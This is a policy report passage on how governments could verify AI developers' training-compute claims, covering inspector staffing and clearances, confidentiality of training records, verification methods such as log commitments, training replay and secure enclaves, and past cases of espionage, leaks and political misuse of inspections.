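The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They alert the office to systemic risks, advise it on classifying and evaluating models, and help national authorities. The Commission lists eight areas of expertise for the panel, including compute measurement.

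The panel can include people whom the AI Office can't employ. Members needn't be EU citizens, and they include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two Americans, but no country may have more than three members. Most work at universities. Members serve in a personal capacity and have signed confidentiality declarations.

Some members have ties to the auditing business. Miles Brundage was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers. The Commission publishes members' interest declarations, so outsiders can check for conflicts of interest.

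Advisers with other jobs can't replace a permanent inspectorate, but they could help, most of all with questions that come up repeatedly, such as the highest utilisation a developer could achieve on a new chip. Staff inspectors could then apply the answer to each case.

### How many inspectors a government might need

Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of audit staff for advanced AI. They divided the number of audit staff at regulators of other industries by each industry's revenue, then scaled the ratios to the revenue of American generative AI, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The last column below shows their ratios multiplied by 25.

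| What the regulator oversees | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,822 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,667 |

The lowest figure comes from an industry where private firms do the assessments. The estimate of hundreds applies if AI turns out to be as risky as industries where officials are closely involved, and if a few companies continue to dominate AI.

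The inputs are rough. Regulators rarely publish how many people work on audits, so the researchers often assumed that an office divided its staff equally among its duties. Revenue also means different things in different rows. For aircraft it is industry sales, but for nuclear plants it is only cybersecurity spending, about $0.36 billion, which makes the nuclear ratio look high. That ratio also appears to contain an error, since 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, not 66.67.

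Using 2024 revenue is a bigger problem now because the industry has grown so quickly. If its revenue were ten times as large, the aircraft ratio would imply about 7,200 auditors, even if developers trained no more models above the threshold. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits and call their figures a first, simplistic estimate.

European proposals are similar in size. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 staff in the AI Office's compliance and safety units.

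All these figures cover the supervision of AI in general, and a compute inspectorate could be much smaller. Suppose it received 40 claims a year and two people spent a month on the documents for each. That is 80 person-months of work, or about seven full-time staff. If ten of the claims were close to a threshold and each needed five more people for two months, the total would rise to about 15 staff. Searching for undeclared runs would take more people, but a body the size of the AI Office seems able to check declared figures.

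### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

A government that can't hire enough experts could let developers' own engineers do some of the checking. The American aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has for decades let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selected and managed them itself. Boeing's unit eventually had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

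Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA specialists didn't know the full extent of the change. An international review in October 2019 found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

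The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but the FAA did not. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases of FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected, so more experts in government would not have been enough.

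The main defence of delegation was that the FAA couldn't have staffed the work itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his own agency, but an official advisory committee also concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue, with improvements.

Elwell's figure also affects the estimate for AI, because the 1,822 staff in Stein and colleagues' calculation work for an agency that delegates much of its workload. Adding Elwell's 10,000 staff would raise the aircraft ratio from 29 staff per $1 billion to about 188, and the estimate for a $25 billion AI industry would be about 4,700 staff.

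Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers to these employees, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Before delegating approval of critical systems, the agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

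Boeing's unit was less independent than an outside auditing firm would be, so its failures are stronger evidence against letting developers certify their own compute than against using private auditors. They also show that the state needs technical knowledge of its own to supervise private experts. The FAA needed to learn that MCAS had changed and to understand why that mattered. A compute regulator would need someone who could recognise that a late stage of training could push a model over the threshold.

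Elwell's defence is much weaker for compute, because a compute check produces one total for each model, whereas an aircraft has thousands of parts and systems that someone must approve. Developers' engineers will still have to explain unfamiliar logs, but a government can probably afford enough specialists of its own to test those explanations.

### Moving between companies and their checkers

Because some of the skills are so scarce, public bodies and evaluators often hire from the companies they check. The AI Office recruited Simon Möller from Google, and the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer. In aviation, Ali Bahrami left a senior FAA post in 2013 for a trade association that represents aircraft manufacturers, then returned in 2017 as the agency's head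 of safety.

Research on other fields suggests that the hope of a future job can make a checker stricter or more lenient. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator and found that ambitious lawyers mostly enforced the law more aggressively, apparently to show off their skill, though some groups of cases showed the opposite. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them.

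Compute auditors are more like the analysts than like securities lawyers. A securities lawyer who wins cases impresses opposing law firms that may want to hire them, while a compute auditor who finds that a developer has crossed a threshold makes trouble for a possible employer. Government inspectors face this conflict of interest as much as private auditors do, and the pay gap makes it worse for the inspectors.

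Long cooling-off periods would reduce the temptation but could discourage people from taking auditing jobs. If a compute auditor joined a developer, officials could also re-measure the totals that the auditor had approved for it over the previous year. American law already requires rating agencies to review an analyst's past work when the analyst joins a company whose debt he or she recently helped to rate.

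### Who is qualified to audit in Illinois

Audits of AI developers in Illinois will soon show how hard it is to find qualified auditors, though these audits cover safety practices rather than compute claims. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. It can't share a financial interest with the developer.

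In a Korea Times article about the law, the two founders of an AI assurance company argue that no existing group of firms is quite suited to the audits. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls and can hire technical staff, but they haven't yet combined audit and technical work. Evaluation laboratories have the technical knowledge but are used to testing models, not certifying that a company followed its rules. Many also do research with the developers they would audit. The founders say the law forbids such relationships, but they describe it as barring shared financial interests, which an unpaid research project might not create.

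For compute, the accounting firms' lack of technical expertise looks easier to fix. The firms already know how to trace invoices and document evidence, and would mainly need to add a few engineers to each team. A legislature that copied the Illinois wording would ask for the wrong expertise, since an expert in model safety may never have read a scheduler log. It could instead require every audit team to include someone who has run a large cluster and someone who has trained a large model.

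## Who may see confidential training details

An engineer qualified to audit a training run would also know how to copy parts of it. A compute law therefore has to specify who may see a developer's records and how much of them is needed to check the developer's claims.

### What a compute check exposes

| Detail | What an outsider learns | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and delivery dates | How large a model the developer can train, and when | Rivals planning their own releases; suppliers negotiating prices |
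| Architecture | How many parameters the model has and how it uses them | Rivals that want the same performance for less money |
| Token counts | How much text the developer used | Rivals; copyright owners preparing a lawsuit |
| Training recipe | The order of the stages, the settings and the mix of data | Rivals and foreign governments with enough chips to repeat it |
| Cluster layout | How the chips connect, and where power and network cables run | Rival data-centre builders; hackers and saboteurs |

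The training recipe is probably the most valuable of these details, because it would spare a rival many failed experiments. The auditor often doesn't need it, since chip-hours and the number format alone can show that a run was too small to cross the European threshold.

Some details also give away others. Anyone who knows a dense model's training compute and its parameter count can estimate how much text the developer used:

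training tokens ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × parameters)

Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count and training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP imply that it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta published that number, but a developer that keeps its token count secret has a reason to object if an auditor publishes its exact compute total.

### Authority, trustworthiness and need

Anyone who reads a developer's logs should have legal authority to see them, a background that makes a leak unlikely, and a task that requires them. A security clearance shows only that a government trusts the person. An American official with a Top Secret clearance has no right to enter a data centre and ask for logs, for example. A European official may have the legal power to demand a developer's documents but no task that requires seeing its learning rates.

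US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, treat need-to-know as a separate decision, in which the person who holds classified information decides whether the recipient requires it for a classified contract or programme. This would work badly for compute if the developer, who holds the logs, could withhold incriminating ones by saying the auditor didn't need them. The regulator should decide, and the developer could appeal. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar limit by letting authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work.

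### How clearance works in the United States

An American can apply for a security clearance only if an agency or an employer with classified work sponsors the application. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, debts, foreign contacts and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether the person is eligible. Automated record checks continue afterwards. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, though a non-citizen can receive limited access to material up to the Secret level.

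ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports the latest average times for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The official figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) are lower, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases and the time officials take to decide whether to grant a clearance. The report gives 40 days for investigations at the level that includes Secret and 60 days at the level that includes Top Secret. GAO has also found inaccuracies in the government's clearance statistics for 2024, some of them caused by a calculation error at the agency that runs most of the investigations.

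An auditing firm could save time by hiring people who already have clearances. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in continuing record checks, according to ClearanceJobs, but presumably very few of them know how to interpret a training log.

An auditing firm also needs its own clearance before its staff can see classified material. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a firm can't apply for itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and it must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. It must be organized under US law, operate in the United States, and have a cleared senior manager and security officers. It needs separate approval to store classified material. It can't advertise its clearance, so an auditor couldn't use one to attract developers.

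The agency responsible for facility clearances says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables", according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site.

### Foreign ownership

If a London evaluation firm set up an American subsidiary to audit compute, the subsidiary would be ineligible for access to classified information until it had dealt with its parent's influence. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a firm is under foreign influence if a foreign owner could direct its affairs in a way that exposes classified information, even if the owner has never used that power.

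The remedy depends on how much control the parent has. If it holds too few shares to elect a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified work might be enough. If it owns the whole firm, it could keep a minority of the board seats under a special security agreement, or transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement.

A firm's foreign contracts and income also count. The firm may be able to remedy this by reducing or diversifying its foreign income. For a compute auditor, doing so could conflict with limits on how much it can depend on one client's fees, which push it to take on more clients, perhaps including foreign developers. Answering one broad question about agreements with foreigners also takes companies months, according to an industry representative's complaint in Information Security Oversight Office (2026).

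A government can apply an ownership test without requiring security clearance. In May 2026 the US defence department proposed extending its foreign-ownership reviews to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The law firm Pillsbury says this could affect 37,740 entities, nearly 20 times as many as before. A compute law could apply the same test to auditors.

### Britain and the European Union

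Britain also requires a sponsor, but it relies more on residence than on citizenship. It normally requires five years' residence for a Security Check, the usual clearance for secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which covers the most sensitive posts. Some posts also have nationality rules. A firm that keeps secret government material on its own premises needs a facility clearance.

The European Union has no vetting service of its own. If a Commission official needs access to EU information classified as confidential or higher, the official's home country vets them, and the Commission then authorises access. A team of five inspectors from five countries could therefore face five different procedures and waiting times. National authorities also clear firms. Access to information at the lowest EU classification, "restricted", requires a security briefing and a need to know the information,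 but no clearance.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Most training details are trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Classified information, as defined in the eCFR, is information that the government designates as needing protection. In the United States, only officials with written authority can classify something in the first place. A 2009 executive order lets them classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which doesn't normally include a private developer's logs. An agency that analysed those logs could still classify its own analysis.

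Security clearance rules don't automatically cover checks of a developer's compute claims. An auditor without a clearance can lawfully read a developer's training recipe if the developer agrees. A cleared auditor who sold the recipe to a rival would break trade-secret law, and probably a contract, but usually not the rules on classified information. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

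This also makes clearance hard to obtain. *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of a genuine need for classified access among the main reasons officials reject sponsorship requests. An auditor that handled only trade secrets would have no such need. Josh Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack clearances, but a compute auditor might not qualify for one, however trustworthy its staff were. If Congress required clearance for compute audits, it would have to change the eligibility rules or classify part of the work.

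### What a clearance requirement would cost

Requiring security clearances could severely limit the supply of auditors, because so few people can judge a training log. Suppose 300 qualified people don't work for developers. If 60% of them are US citizens and half of those are willing to go through vetting, 90 remain. The requirement would exclude many foreign researchers working in the United States, regardless of their honesty. Vetting could also take longer than the training being audited. Llama 3.1 405B used about as many chip-hours as its cluster could supply in 79 days, so a developer could train a model of that size twice while an auditor waited for a Secret clearance.

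Classification would also make the findings harder to challenge. A judge can read trade secrets in private and let the other side's lawyers see them under a protective order. If the evidence is classified, those lawyers may need security clearances, and the US government can ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The public might learn only that people with clearances had checked a figure and were satisfied.

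Governments can vet people without giving them access to classified material. The United States already does this for "public trust" positions, where a dishonest worker could damage confidence in the government but not endanger national security. The Performance Accountability Council notes that many contractors hold such positions. Similar vetting would suit most compute auditors. A security clearance makes sense for the few who would see intelligence about foreign data centres or work at a classified site.

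### Reading rooms

Vetting auditors reduces the risk of leaks, and so does showing them fewer secrets. The simplest way to show them less is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The developer puts the logs on an offline computer on its premises, and the auditor reads them there, without a phone, and leaves with notes. Lawyers in American patent cases already review source code in much the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

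The developer will want to check the auditor's notes for secrets before they leave the room, which gives it a chance to remove an embarrassing number. The regulator should settle disputes over what to remove. The developer could also watch which files the auditor opens. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators, like developers, need confidentiality, and that current methods protect evaluators poorly. A compute auditor would need confidentiality most when choosing which logs to test.

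Reading rooms mainly require travel and skilled staff time, so they suit a handful of audits a year. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical infrastructure that can handle many more audits.

### Commitments to logs

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer commit to the contents of a log without showing it to anyone. A hash function turns the log into a short string of characters, and changing even one digit of the log produces a different string. The developer sends the regulator the string for each day's log during training. If an auditor asks a year later for the log of 3 March, they can recompute its string and compare it with the one the regulator received to see whether anyone has altered the log.

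A rival that gets hold of the string could work out the contents of a log with few possible values. If the file contained only a chip count, for example, the rival could try every number up to a million until one produced the same string. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the string. It can also commit to each entry separately, which lets it later reveal one job without revealing the others.

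Committing to a log takes little computation and is well established for ordinary files, but it proves only that the log hasn't changed since. If a developer wrote a false log on 3 March, the commitment would not reveal that it was false.

Shavit would reduce that risk by having the chips make the commitments. Each time a chip saved a copy of part of the model, it would also record a hash of that copy. An inspector who sampled the chips, on site or at a neutral location, would see only the hashes and not the model. The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely a random chip is to hold evidence:

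chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and each saves a copy about once every ten days. Performing 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would take about 3,900 of these chips running at full speed. About 95% of those would have saved at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip would have about a 3.7% chance of holding an incriminating hash. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspector would need to examine 62 chips a month.

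Copies saved before the run passes the threshold prove nothing, so this calculation applies to a run that reaches twice the threshold. To catch a run just over 10^25, inspectors would have to set their target at half that amount and examine about twice as many chips. Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of this size among ten million chips worldwide. Inspectors would also have to check the chips for physical damage, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can tamper with its security features.

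### Replaying parts of the training

A hash is more useful if an inspector can test the history behind it by re-running part of the training. Once the developer has committed to its training records, the inspector picks two consecutive saved versions of the model at random and repeats the training between them. If the history is true, the result should nearly match the later version.

This would expose the developer in the earlier example, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens but declared 4 trillion. Each interval would contain, on average, about four times the declared amount of training, so a replay of most intervals would end far from the next saved version.

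A developer could instead declare the main run truthfully and leave out the last stage of training. Every declared interval would then pass, so the inspector must also compare the last saved version with the model on the market. The inspector should also check that the first saved version consists of random numbers, because otherwise the developer may have started from a model it had already trained in secret.

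Replaying an entire training run would cost as much as the original. Replaying 1% of Llama's training would take about 308,000 H100-hours, or roughly $600,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Large training runs aren't perfectly repeatable, so the results won't match exactly. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and researchers still need to show that a developer can't hide cheating within it. Whoever runs the replay needs the data and code, so the developer would want it done somewhere neither side could copy them.

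### Code that both sides inspect

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. The chip also issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. Two parties can agree on a program, put their secrets into the enclave and receive only the answer.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. The trial examined whether two organisations could test a model without either revealing its secrets to the other. It used public substitutes for both sides' secrets: GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests.

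A researcher first wrote the test program using made-up versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed the program, along with rules on what it could use and who would see the results, and signed it. The enclave, on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud, received the encrypted model and data, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Writing and approving the program and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The chips run less than 5% slower in this mode. The test therefore mainly took up people's time, and real secrets would probably need much longer reviews by lawyers and security staff.

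In the trial, the researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer might not accept in a compute check. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as future work and warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets.

A trial in August 2026 used real secrets. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

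Both trials tested what a model could do, not how much compute it took to train. For a compute check, the developer would load its logs, and an agreed program would add up the FLOP and report only whether the total was above 10^25. This would prove only that the program had added up the supplied logs correctly. The logs could still be incomplete or false, so the auditor would also need commitments made during training and, where possible, a cloud provider's invoices.

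Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the method from the 2024 trial could work at scale today and is probably good enough for commercial models. That seems optimistic, given the problems that Trask and colleagues left open. Harack is more cautious about state secrets, because the United States or China might be able to break existing enclaves, and suggests checking those in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The same precaution would help with large developers that own their data centres, since they have physical access to the chips and a reason to cheat.

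| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The records that the auditor read support the figure | Days of skilled work per audit | Routine in other fields |
| Commitments to logs | Nobody has changed the logs since the commitment | Very low for files; new software for chips | Established for files; a research design for chips |
| Replaying sampled steps | The declared training produced the saved versions | About 1% of the original compute for a 1% sample | Research, with exact matching unsolved |
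| Jointly inspected code in an enclave | The agreed program gave this answer on the supplied data | Under 5% of chip speed, plus setup and approval | Trials on model tests, none on compute |

### Whether a state may hold the secrets

Even if a check were perfectly secure, people would still disagree about who is entitled to see the training details. Supporters of state access point out that governments already hold comparable secrets, such as the descriptions of manufacturing processes that drug regulators receive and the company accounts that tax authorities see. Elected legislators decide what these agencies may demand, and courts can stop them from demanding more.

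Opponents reply that the state has other interests in AI. It buys models for its armed forces, and it may want a domestic company to catch up with a foreign one. An American developer might accept European officials checking its compute figure but object to their keeping its training recipe.

Officials don't have to keep the logs they inspect. They could require the developer to preserve the logs under a commitment, in case they later have to defend their finding in court. A law could also forbid officials to use the logs for anything else or pass them to other agencies, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether officials obeyed.

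### Whether a private firm may serve rivals

A private auditor probably works for the developer's competitors too, even if it has the developer's consent. An engineer who audited two rivals could return every document and still remember which training method worked better. Large accounting firms assign separate teams to competing clients, but a specialist firm with two qualified engineers can hardly do so.

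A rule could bar anyone who has read one developer's training recipe from reading a rival's for a year. If each audit needed two engineers, auditing ten developers in the same year would take 20. A government inspectorate would need the same rule, since its staff might otherwise read all ten recipes and later join one of the companies. As Harack points out, both sides can confirm that jointly inspected code keeps nothing except the answer. This is an advantage over using engineers, since no one can confirm what they will remember.

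The developer's records may also contain other parties' confidential information, such as a chip maker's prices or details of a cloud provider's other customers. Even if the developer consents to disclosure, it can't always waive those parties' rights. A statute could authorise the auditor to see such records where the check requires them.

### Who should receive the results

Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. For compute, the regulator should always get the full calculation, because the developer's legal duties depend on it. A foreign regulator with a different threshold could receive the total without the logs, if the law or the developer allowed it.

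The public needs less detail. A notice could name the auditor, state whether the model was above or below each threshold, and describe the evidence and the level of assurance. If people wanted to know more about the model's size, the regulator could publish a range, such as 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knew the parameter count could then estimate the number of training tokens only to within a factor of three.

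## Espionage, leaks and political misuse of inspections

Vetting and technical controls can keep most training details from unauthorized people. They protect less well against an inspector who also works for an intelligence agency, a leak by someone with legitimate access, or an official who uses an inspection to pressure a company. All of these have happened in other fields, though no public case involves a compute check.

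### Eavesdropping through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Because Iraq hid much of what it had and UNSCOM had no intelligence service, UNSCOM asked governments for help. The United States lent it a spy plane, and UNSCOM's chairman said that at least 40 other countries contributed, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999).

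UNSCOM's leaders knew of one American eavesdropping operation. Inspectors carried scanners in backpacks to listen to the Iraqi security units that moved weapons material. In March 1998 American agents replaced the scanners with hidden automatic devices that sent recordings to the National Security Agency (NSA). The United States gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so what it kept could help track his guards or choose bombing targets. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called this material a by-product of the inspectors' work. One official told TIME that it had "helped us only moderately".

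Gellman (1999) described another operation in the Washington Post, citing documents and unnamed officials. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites and, from March 1996, sent their pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave messages, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but neither of the two chairmen. Officials had considered the risk that discovery could discredit international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely.

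The evidence for the first operation is stronger, because the Clinton administration confirmed it. A White House spokesman wouldn't say whether UNSCOM had been told about the second, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story of the second operation because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. He later accused the United States of exploiting the inspections, partly to find out where Saddam Hussein was hiding, but was unclear about what had happened during his own term, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that some inspectors had "certainly" also worked for intelligence services, though he didn't know how often.

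### What the spying cost the inspectors

UNSCOM's inspections had ended before the first reports of eavesdropping appeared in January 1999. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left that December, just before American and British air strikes. The reports made UNSCOM very hard to revive, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Blix called the scandal one reason for the change, while Ekeus blamed the British government, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after leaving.

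Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, Washington had said that Iraq was hiding weapons, and Gellman's report suggests that both were right. A developer that had understated its compute could likewise accuse its inspectors, perhaps correctly, of spying.

Iraq was a defeated enemy under sanctions, so the case is weak evidence about officials who inspect companies in their own country. It is much more relevant to inspections across borders. If an international agreement put power meters or cameras in data centres, the governments best able to supply them would also have the most capable intelligence agencies. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA, which received the intercepts from Iraq, review AI models before release. Foreign developers may not want to give that agency access to their training clusters.

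### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran often cites UNSCOM when it accuses the IAEA of spying, but the agency has acknowledged far less. In a September 2025 report, it said two experienced inspectors had mistakenly taken documents describing the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna, according to Tabnak (2025), an Iranian news site. The documents should have stayed in the agency's office at the plant. Iran withdrew the inspectors' accreditation. The agency called this unjustified and said the documents contained nothing that endangered the plant's security. The inspectors broke the rules on handling documents, but that doesn't show they were spying.

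Other accusations have no known independent confirmation. In July 2025 an Iranian member of parliament said that his country had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes and that Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had passed Iranian reports to Israel, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2025). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made a similar claim about Grossi in 2026, and the IAEA didn't immediately respond, according to CNC TV Granma's *Irán acusa a la OIEA de compartir información con sus adversarios*.

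Iran also objects to how other governments used the agency's official findings. A critical report in May 2025 led the agency's board to declare Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the day after the vote. Grossi stood by the report and denied that it had given diplomatic cover for the attack, according to TRT World's *IAEA removes inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry repeated the charge after the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Confidentiality rules can't solve this, because the board is supposed to receive the findings. An accurate report that a Chinese developer had crossed a compute threshold could similarly help Washington justify new limits on chip exports.

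The dispute has become an obstacle to new inspections. In a letter to the agency, Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that inspection data must stay confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A reward like that could tempt an inspector even if the agency did nothing wrong.

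### A private firm with hidden owners

Using a private auditor wouldn't remove the risk of espionage. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was private and Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story only in 2020.

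An intelligence agency could own or infiltrate an auditing firm, as happened with the equipment supplier Crypto AG. Accreditation bodies would normally check who owns a firm, but they might well miss an owner that two governments had worked to conceal.

### Leaks from public bodies and private firms

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel files of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They had also stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including questionnaires from applicants for security clearances. American officials suspected China, which denied involvement. A government that vets its compute auditors creates similar files, which a foreign intelligence service could use to identify auditors with debts.

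The leak from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, came from someone with authorised access. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for an IRS contractor, copied the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to the New York Times and the news site ProPublica. He had sought the job to get Trump's returns. In January 2024, a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

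Private firms have misused government secrets for profit. Peter Collins, a partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury on new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He had signed confidentiality agreements but shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to win work from companies that the laws would affect. After a Senate committee published emails showing this in 2023, PwC Australia's chief executive resigned and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

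In the United States, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms, planned to inspect. KPMG had hired a former PCAOB employee who brought information with him, and others at the board leaked more. KPMG staff then reviewed the listed audits before the inspectors did. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this and partly for cheating on training exams. A similar leak would ruin compute back-checks, because a dishonest auditor that knew which four of 40 audits officials would recheck could lie safely in the other 36.

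These cases don't favour either public or private checkers, because each involved both sectors. The hackers who stole the background checks used a contractor's login, Littlejohn worked for a contractor, Collins was advising a government, and KPMG got its lists from its inspectorate. Secrets seem to be at particular risk when the two sectors share them, which is a reason not to divide a compute audit between the sectors. But four well-known cases can't show which sector leaks more often. Public bodies also hold more records and may have to disclose thefts that a private firm could keep secret.

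Spreading the records among several firms would make leaks smaller but more likely, with less effect on the expected harm. If every archive had a 2% chance of a breach each year, a single government archive holding ten developers' records would have a 2% chance of exposing all ten. Five independent firms with two developers each would have almost a 10% chance of at least one breach, but each breach would expose only two developers. Both arrangements would expose an average of 0.2 developers a year. A single archive may be easier to defend, but it is also a more attractive target.

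### Inspection as political pressure

Officials who can choose which companies to inspect can use that power to target their critics. An inspection takes up a developer's time and may worry its investors, even if the company's compute figure turns out to be right.

Biased selection can be hard to prove. Suppose a regulator inspects three of ten developers each year, chosen at random. A particular developer has a 2.7% chance of being chosen three years in a row, which would look suspicious, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is about 26%. Developers could trust the selection more if the regulator drew the names in front of independent witnesses.

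Officials can also threaten to use other powers. The European Commission's rules let it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a violation. Regulators may need this power in an emergency, but a developer that feared losing the European market might give in to demands on an unrelated matter. There is no public evidence that the Commission has misused the power.

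Governments can favour a company as well as punish one. In 2019 the German regulator BaFin banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on its accounts. BaFin said it was protecting the market from suspected manipulation, but critics thought it was protecting a national champion. Wirecard collapsed the next year. A compute regulator could favour a domestic developer less visibly by letting it exclude synthetic data that a foreign rival had to count.

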